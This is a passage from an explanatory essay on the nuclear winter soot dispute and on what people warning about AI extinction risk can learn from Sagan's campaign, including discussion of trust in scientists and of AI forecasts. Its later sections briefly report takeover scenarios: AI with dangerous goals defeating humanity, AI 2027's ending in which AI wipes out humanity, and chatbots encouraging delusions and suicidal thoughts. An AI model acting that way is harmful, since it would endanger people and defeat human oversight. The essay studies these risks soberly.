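| Buildings of the 1940s instead of modern ones | 1 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Burned area assumed to grow in proportion to yield | 2 to 3 | 2.5 |
| 80% of soot reaching the stratosphere instead of 6 to 20% | 4 to 13 | 8.5 |
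| All six multiplied together | 48 to 468 | 191 |

Bean relied on the low end of his range. Dividing 180 Tg by 48 leaves 3.8 Tg, so even an all-out war would have about the effect that Toon and Robock predicted for a war between India and Pakistan. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2023, multiplied the midpoints to get the single figure of 191. Dividing by 191 leaves 0.9 Tg, which would cool the Earth by about 0.2°C.

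If Bean was right about the direction of every error but overstated its size, the true correction at each step might be the square root of his. A factor of 1.5 would become 1.2, and 8.5 would become 2.9. The combined factor would fall from 191 to about 13.8, reducing 180 Tg of soot to 13 Tg. No single correction would change by more than a factor of three, but the resulting soot estimate would be 14 times Bean's. His estimate implies negligible cooling, whereas 13 Tg is more than double the soot of the India-Pakistan war. The square root is only illustrative, and puts the estimate halfway between Bean's and Toon's on a logarithmic scale.

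Multiplying single estimates in this way can mislead in either direction. Suppose a calculation has six independent steps that are equally uncertain in proportional terms, and a slightly cautious researcher picks a value at each step that the truth has a one-in-four chance of exceeding. The truth then has only about a one-in-20 chance of exceeding the final product, so six moderate choices have produced something close to a worst case. A sceptic who leans just as slightly the other way will end up near the opposite extreme. Bean accused Toon and Robock of the first error, with some justification, but his own table could be accused of the second.

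The steps also depend on one another. David Denkenberger, who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), pointed out in reply that if each bomb burned a smaller area, the areas spared would mostly be thinly built places with little fuel, so halving the area would cut the soot by less than half. Similarly, cutting the number of warheads by a third would cut the soot by less than a third, because the remaining warheads would go to the densest targets.

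One of Bean's factors also seems too large by his own reasoning. He argued that the burned area grows more slowly than yield, and calculated his correction of 2 to 3 for a 400-kiloton warhead. But the scenario he was correcting used 100-kiloton warheads, for which his scaling rules give about 1.5 to 1.9. Denkenberger at first accepted that some correction was needed, but later withdrew this concession because heat radiation, unlike blast, spreads over an area nearly proportional to yield.

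Bean's best evidence concerned the last and largest factor, the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere. The Australian bushfires of 2019–20 burned some 400 Tg of wood, and by his calculation only about 2% of their soot got that high. He also cited the lack of any climate effect from the Kuwaiti oil fires. Denkenberger answered that a bushfire advances along a narrow front, so its smoke mixes with cool air and stops rising sooner than a firestorm's. The height of a plume grows with the fourth root of the fire's power, and a firestorm could be about a thousand times as powerful as the largest Kuwaiti well fire, which implies a plume more than five times as high. That is a good reason not to apply the 2% figure to burning cities, but it doesn't establish 80%, and Bean was entitled to ask for a model checked against real fires.

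### From Hinge's firestorms to Grilo's extinction estimate

Denkenberger's own simulation, which put the chance of firestorms at roughly 50%, had a median of about 30 Tg for a full-scale war, close to Rodriguez's figure. In 2023 Michael Hinge, also of ALLFED, expected 20 to 50 Tg from a war between Russia and NATO in which both sides attacked cities extensively. He expected average global temperature to fall by 2 to 6°C two or three years later.

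Hinge mainly argued that the two laboratories were disputing the wrong war, because both had modelled 15-kiloton bombs. An 800-kiloton Russian warhead can start fires over 384 square kilometres, compared with 11 for the Hiroshima bomb, and cities such as New York and Moscow hold far more fuel than the suburb Los Alamos modelled. One of the only two nuclear attacks on cities had been followed by a firestorm. Hinge did not think every large warhead would cause one, but he thought a few hundred firestorms would be enough to cause a nuclear winter.

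Grilo objected that a firestorm might not be enough. A firestorm formed in the Los Alamos run with 72 grams of fuel, but only about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere. In October 2024 Hinge added a study that weakens this objection, *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*. When water vapour in a rising plume condenses, it releases heat, which drives the plume higher. The Los Alamos simulations left this out because they used dry air. The study put the humidity needed at about 50%, which is common in most of the world for most of the year. If that is right, the 6% is too low for many cities, though the study does not give the correct percentage.

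In October 2023 Grilo published his own analysis. He did contract work for ALLFED, but his results were much less alarming than those of Denkenberger and Hinge. He expected a large nuclear war to produce 22 Tg of soot and 392 million famine deaths, while Rodriguez had estimated 30 Tg and 5.5 billion deaths. Their soot estimates were fairly close, so most of the difference in deaths must come from how each of them estimated famine from a given amount of soot, a step that neither Los Alamos nor Bean had examined.

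Grilo's soot figure gave the Los Alamos and Toon results equal weight. He reported that deaths would be 0.12 times as high if he trusted only the Los Alamos results and 8.3 times as high if he trusted only Toon's. Those two numbers multiply to about one because he took the midpoint on a scale of ratios, as in the square-root example above. Someone who thinks each side has an even chance of being right should instead average the two death estimates, which gives about 1.6 billion, four times Grilo's estimate.

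Grilo went further on extinction, putting the annual risk that nuclear war would soon wipe out humanity at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about one in 170 billion. Professional-grade forecasters in a tournament had given a figure some 600,000 times higher. His estimate relied heavily on the assumption that humanity would have a one-in-a-million chance of dying out if the world could not grow enough food. He took this from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. One commenter replied that the relevant lifespan is that of a starving species, not species in general. Another argued that nobody can be so sure of a model, and that even a 10% chance of the true risk exceeding one in 100,000 would make the risk to plan around at least one in a million, however low the model's output. Grilo answered that a subject can be hard to model without being dangerous, and that he had already allowed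 for unknown factors. The second commenter's arithmetic is right, but it leaves open whether the 10% is reasonable.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, agreed with Grilo that people should not focus on nuclear war as a direct cause of extinction, but he thought the calculation missed most of the danger. He argued that a war that destroyed the present nuclear powers could end international cooperation, weaken democracy and lead states to release biological weapons. It could also decide which government developed powerful AI, and so whose values shaped the future. He noted that this argument does not depend on an "extreme and plausibly exaggerated nuclear winter". Grilo accepted that such effects were relevant but thought little research supported them, and he suspected that the chance of a nuclear war leading to permanent AI-backed tyranny was tiny.

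### The National Academies and the politics of the evidence

The US Congress had meanwhile ordered an independent review, which the National Academies published on 25 June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee ran no models of its own and did not predict the outcome of any particular war. It proposed four scenarios for others to study, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. The largest has fewer than half the warheads of the 2008 scenario, partly because the committee thought countries would use about half their arsenals and keep the rest in reserve.

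The National Academies committee found large uncertainties at every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and stressed that they accumulate. It considered the behaviour of the climate relatively well understood, but fires, emissions and human reactions much less so. Researchers have poor data on what modern cities contain that would burn, and most models of rising smoke cannot represent moisture and clouds properly, the weakness Hinge had identified in the Los Alamos work. But the committee also told researchers to stop relying on simple assumptions about how high smoke rises, a criticism that applies to Toon's 80% figure. It recommended that US agencies run competing models on the same inputs and compare the results.

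Ross, a historian at Georgetown University, observes that the committee largely avoided saying which studies deserved more trust. He attributes the dispute to the scientists' institutions. University and civilian scientists have generally found severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have generally questioned it. In his account, the laboratories benefit from a strategy that relies on the ability to launch a first strike, and Sagan's argument about first strikes undercuts that strategy. Ross also complains that the laboratories do not collaborate with civilian researchers, despite having far more resources.

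The pattern he describes is real, but it has exceptions. Livermore's scientists predicted severe cooling in their internal 1983 study, and their 2020 results support Toon's group if enough fuel burns. The civilian scientists have interests too. Ross concedes that they were not politically neutral, and the movement's funders have paid for much of their recent work. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, recommended about $6 million for Toon's and Robock's research in 2017 and 2020. An institution's interests are a reason to check its assumptions, and outsiders can check many of them here, such as the golf course in the fuel estimate.

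Checking the rest requires measurements that nobody has made. Toon noted in the abstract for a Stanford University lecture on 13 October 2026, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (CISAC, 2026), that there are no measurements of smoke from burning buildings. Satellites could now map the types and volumes of buildings worldwide, which would improve the fuel estimates. Yet he wrote that "no federal agency has developed a research program", despite the National Academies' recommendation. Toon would be an obvious candidate for funding from such a program, but the committee's list of missing data supports his view that the research is needed.

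The next official assessment will come from the United Nations, which last made a study of this kind in 1988. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) records that 144 states voted in committee on 1 November 2024 to set up a panel of 21 experts. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against, the United States abstained and China voted in favour. The members include Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, according to New India Abroad's *Indian origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*. Ross had singled out Dubey for telling the National Academies committee that scientists should be "very even handed" about nuclear winter because of its implications for national security. The panel first met in September 2025 and was still working in November 2026. It will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects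 of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office.

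## What AI risk researchers have taken from the case

Most people who have drawn lessons from Sagan's campaign were thinking about nuclear war, not AI, and some who argue for loud warnings about AI don't mention nuclear winter. But both groups are arguing about how far a public warning can go beyond the evidence before it does more harm than good.

### Distrust of the messengers

A member of the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the movement should celebrate Sagan instead of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a computer's report of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. The member said that Petrov just happened to be on duty, whereas Sagan had researched a danger, argued for action "with good epistemics" (sound habits of reasoning), and apparently helped to persuade Gorbachev. A year later, a commenter called Michael replied that Sagan probably did not have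 good epistemics, citing the division among scientists, the suspicion that the 1983 study leaned towards alarm to promote disarmament, and the Kuwait fires. He added that he had low confidence in this view and had based it mostly on Wikipedia.

The first member largely agreed, but couldn't tell whether Sagan had exaggerated on purpose or had used poor methods. The difference matters to anyone who wants to imitate him, because an honest campaigner can decide not to exaggerate but needs outside critics to find mistakes in a method.

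Another complaint was about *How would a nuclear war between Russia and the US affect you personally?* (2023), a video from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on both nuclear weapons and AI. When Görlitz (2023) reposted the video on the Forum, Robert Cousineau objected that it presented nuclear winter without saying that today's arsenals made one quite unlikely. He wrote that a well-informed friend would spot the error and "then discount other things I say about X-Risk" (existential risk, the danger of human extinction or permanent collapse).

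Cousineau's principle is stronger than the example he gave for it. He linked to Luisa Rodriguez's study as evidence against the video, but Geoffrey Miller pointed out that she still expected a war to kill roughly 30 to 90% of humanity. So Cousineau's friend might have been wrong, not the video. Even so, the institute could have answered the objection with a sentence about the uncertainty.

Carl Shulman described the same discounting among officials in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin. Because Sagan was an anti-nuclear activist as well as a scientist, Shulman said, people in the military establishment had reason to wonder whether his politics had influenced the assumptions in the models. Shulman therefore supported funding more research, and he especially valued critical work that would show if the theory was wrong. This is more practical than asking scientists to have no politics, but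 it works only if the critics get enough money and data.

Bean, the blogger who had cut the soot estimate by a factor of 191, is one reader who stopped listening. When David Denkenberger defended the physics of tall smoke plumes, Bean replied that he had "heard enough crying wolf on this", and named Sagan's forecast about Kuwait as the most prominent case. He wanted someone to validate the models against real fires first. He also refused to consider anything from Toon or Turco, because he thought they had botched the parts he could check. The demand for validation is reasonable, and a forecaster's record is fair evidence of how careful he is, but the height of a plume doesn't depend on who calculates it. Another commenter, who also trusted the Los Alamos model, thought the argument about wide fires was sound and that applying it to oil wells had been silly.

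In *EA on nuclear war and expertise* (2022), Bean had already made a broader complaint about competence. Rodriguez had written that a plastic coating on American submarines disperses radar signals, but the tiles protect against sonar. She had also assumed that nearly all submarine warheads would survive an attack, although each operational submarine spends about a third of its time in port between patrols. Bean feared that experts who noticed such errors would dismiss the whole analysis. A reviewer of the research at Rethink Priorities replied that many experts had given feedback without this problem arising, and that the errors had little effect on the conclusions. Bean then softened his claim from "will" to "might", but added that the work gave "excellent ammo" to anyone looking for a reason to reject it.

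Haydn Belfield, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought the movement had been "appropriately humble and exploratory" about nuclear winter. He argued that it had mostly paid for research into the size of the problem, and that its case for reducing nuclear risk did not depend on the answer. His description fits Rodriguez, who gave wide ranges and corrected her estimate in public. In the same discussion, Bean rejected the 2022 famine study because of who had written it, saying he had "no reason to trust them to actually be doing science". Belfield objected that this was a personal attack on a paper with ten authors. Bean then gave the argument he should have started with, which was that the study used the soot models he had criticised.

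None of these remarks mentions AI, though Cousineau's "X-Risk" includes it and Michael thought Sagan's example could help with sensitive political subjects generally. Bean's post is hard to apply to AI research because he thought such errors were unlikely in the fields where the movement was most involved, which include AI. His warning applies better to AI researchers who write about biology or military strategy.

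### The argument for speaking out

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Nate Soares addresses people who fear that AI could cause human extinction but prefer to talk in public about job losses or deepfakes. The piece is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that listeners notice when people promote a concern they privately consider secondary, and stop trusting them. They add that action against deepfakes wouldn't prevent superintelligence, an AI better than humans at almost every mental task, and that there may be no time to introduce the subject gradually. Soares recalls a dinner at which worried guests brought up AI-assisted terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was much more afraid of an AI that improved itself and wiped everyone out.

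This is a good argument against hiding a belief, but Sagan was open about his fears. His mistake was to make the evidence sound firmer than it was, which a sincere person can also do. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, criticizes the book's certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. Kraus replies that nobody yet knows how hard it is to give such a system safe goals, whether a system with bad goals could defeat humanity, or what people will do before superintelligence exists.

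Yudkowsky accepts that the message may put some people off. "Someone, at some point, just has to say what’s actually happening", he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. Albergotti was not persuaded and complained that there is no way to disprove the book's claim. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, also doubted that AI was leading to human extinction, but he endorsed the book and called for prudent steps against the worst outcomes. An emphatic warning evidently does not put off every sceptic, although authors choose which endorsements to print.

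The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Managers of the space shuttle *Challenger* said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests a crude ceiling on the risk based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. Even a one-in-ten-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, so a low probability alone is no reason to ignore the risk.

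Price was answering a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, the journal that had published Emanuel's and Teller's attacks on the nuclear winter campaign. The editors had told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price thought people needed far stronger evidence to set the danger aside than to ask others to examine it.

But believing in a risk should take more evidence than deciding to examine it, and Sagan's own rule that apocalyptic claims need higher standards of evidence applies to belief. *The nontrivial probability gambit*, a post on the philosophy blog Reflective Altruism, finds the claim that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk implausible to begin with, and calls for extended, rigorous argument before raising its probability. Without such a requirement, anyone could claim the attention of governments by describing a bigger catastrophe. Price's partial answer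 is to listen to experts. He notes that leading AI scientists are among the worried, but concedes that there are major figures on both sides.

Scott Alexander, in an essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), considers what follows when experts have raised the alarm before and nothing happened. He imagines a doctor who warns a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an untested drug because it might be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning at 250 and 500 milligrams, and the patient, who by now thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 and dies. Alexander applies this to people who worried about each new size of AI model, arguing that a warning that something might happen is not a failed prediction when it doesn't happen.

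A reader asked when the doctor should admit that the drug was harmless. Another gave the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will occur within 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. One day without the event should barely lower that person's confidence, but 990 such days should lower it to about 50%. This calculation works only because the person specified a period. If a warning specifies no period, no number of days without the event can refute it, even if it is wrong.

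Alexander's defence doesn't cover Sagan's warning about Kuwait, because Sagan predicted particular effects instead of only saying that nobody knew whether the smoke was safe. People who warn about AI could avoid some later arguments by saying whether they are refusing to call a system safe or predicting what it will do.

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack use nuclear winter as a model of the harm AI could do, rather than as a model for warning about it. In CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat*, they object to comparing AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack, because all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. They think AI looks more like the slow, uncertain disruption of a nuclear winter, and point to disinformation, polarisation and fake media. The comparison helps show how damage could reach people far from its source, as famine would in a nuclear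 winter. But it is a loose one, because soot connects the stages of a nuclear winter, while the AI harms they list have several causes.

### Does advocacy cost credibility?

The cautionary reading assumes that scientists who campaign lose the public's trust. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They showed each of 1,235 American adults a biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts under his name. Some posts only gave information, while others called for action or for a particular policy. His credibility fell only in the group that saw him call for more nuclear power plants. It stayed high in the other five, including the group that saw him call for limits on carbon dioxide from existing power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a whole did not differ between the groups.

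The public seems to object to some policies more than to advocacy itself. But each participant saw only one post by a stranger, and none later learned that he had been wrong.

Floyd Zhang (2023) found much greater harm in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. In an experiment with 4,260 Americans, he told some of them that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Among Donald Trump's supporters, this sharply reduced trust in the journal, cut requests for its articles on vaccines by more than a third, and lowered trust in scientists in general. Biden's supporters hardly changed their opinion of the journal, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

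Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg reported similar results more recently in *Politicized Scientists* (2024), after asking Americans to rate invented academics with different political posts. Readers found neutral academics the most credible, and credibility fell as the posts became more strongly political, especially among readers on the other side. Warnings about AI do not have to be partisan, so these results are mostly a reason to keep them nonpartisan. Sagan's case is somewhere between the two kinds of experiment. He endorsed no candidate in his articles, but he tied his science to cuts of more than 90% in nuclear arsenals, which Reagan's supporters could easily read as a political programme.

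In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms, which worried people much more throughout. This is good evidence against the *Nature* editors' fear that talk of doomsday distracts from current problems. The researchers measured how much people worried about AI but not how much they trusted those who warned them, so the question of credibility remains open.

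The closest evidence on the effect of false alarms comes from tornado warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different false alarm rates and estimated 12 to 29% more deaths where the rate was one standard deviation higher. People apparently do stop responding, even though Alexander is right that a false alarm need not refute the next one. The percentages don't transfer to AI, because tornado warnings are far more frequent than extinction warnings and residents can judge them from experience.

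### Where AI differs

Developers can test an AI model before they release it, and users can report what it does afterwards, whereas nobody can burn a city to measure the smoke. Kraus mentions chatbots that have encouraged delusions and suicidal thoughts. He also thinks developers could use today's systems to make the next ones safer, and then repeat the process.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to test safely operates "under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare the problem to preparing a spacecraft for Mars with tests done only on Earth. Kraus doubts that the break is so clean, because if abilities grow gradually, tests on one generation should reveal something about the next. The dispute resembles the one over Kuwait, where scientists could study a small case but had to decide how much it resembled the large one. In Kuwait, though, atmospheric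 scientists could give physical reasons, based on measurements, why oil wells were a poor stand-in for a burning city.

AI researchers have no agreed model for working out which measurements matter most, whereas the two sides in the soot dispute at least knew which quantity they disagreed about. Kraus's open questions can also be written as a product of three probabilities, which are the chance that a powerful AI has dangerous goals, the chance that it could then defeat humanity, and the chance that nobody stops it first. Someone who puts each at 90% gets a 73% risk of disaster, while someone who puts each at 30% gets less than 3%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 27, and they have no equivalent of a smoke measurement to bring them closer.

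People who warn about AI also have different interests from those who warned about nuclear winter. Critics suspected Sagan of serving the cause of disarmament. Some who warn about AI work for the companies that build it, and the *Nature* editors suggested that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms attract investment and weakens the case for regulation. It is hard to suspect an employee of this motive when the warning could lead a government to restrict their employer. Insiders may also have seen unreleased models, which makes their testimony more valuable but harder to check. Readers of *Parade* could check Sagan's published assumptions within two months, but a company can keep its evidence private indefinitely.

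### Personal estimates and early checks

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave one of these insider warnings in September 2026. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reports that his personal estimate of the risk of human extinction within a decade was above 10%, and that he judged current models to be low-risk. The two statements are compatible because the first is about systems that people may build over the next ten years and the second is about systems that already exist. They also need different kinds of support. Researchers can test current models and publish the results for others to check, but Hubinger had to base his extinction estimate on guesses about what future systems will be able to do and how companies and governments will behave.

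A journalist who writes that Anthropic's research has found a 10% risk of extinction would be presenting one researcher's opinion as a result. An accurate report would say that a senior researcher there personally thinks the risk is above 10%, give the ten-year period, and include his view of current models. Such details are easily lost, as when Albergotti's article originally reported that 5% of AI researchers believed the technology would lead to extinction. The survey had asked nearly 3,000 experts for a probability, and their median answer was 5%. Half of them had put the chance at 5% or more, but the original wording made extinction seem like the belief of a small minority.

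Forecasts with dates are easier to check. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario *AI 2027* with four co-authors, including Scott Alexander. In the scenario, an AI system surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and speeds up AI research, which produces superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of two endings, AI wipes out humanity in 2030.

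*AI 2027* had only one date in its title. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, as can happen when a forecast has a long tail of later possibilities. Most people who hear of a forecast get no further than the title, and Sagan had the same problem with his nuclear winter article in *Parade*.

By November 2025 Kokotajlo's own estimate was around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. At the end of that year the group released a new model that put full automation of coding several years later than its previous one had. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the change had made the scenario's expert framing look absurd within months, but credited the group for moving the date. The group did this publicly and before the deadline, whereas Sagan discussed his Kuwait error in a book four years after the fires.

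The later date does not show that the forecasters were wrong about the direction of progress. Their forecast drew on the work of METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task AI systems can succeed at 50% of the time, based on the hours a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached as much as 27 hours.

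These measurements test the forecast's timetable much better than its predicted outcome. If an AI surpasses the best programmers in March 2027, the forecast can fairly be called right about the speed, but its claim that such a system would turn on the people who built it would still need separate evidence.
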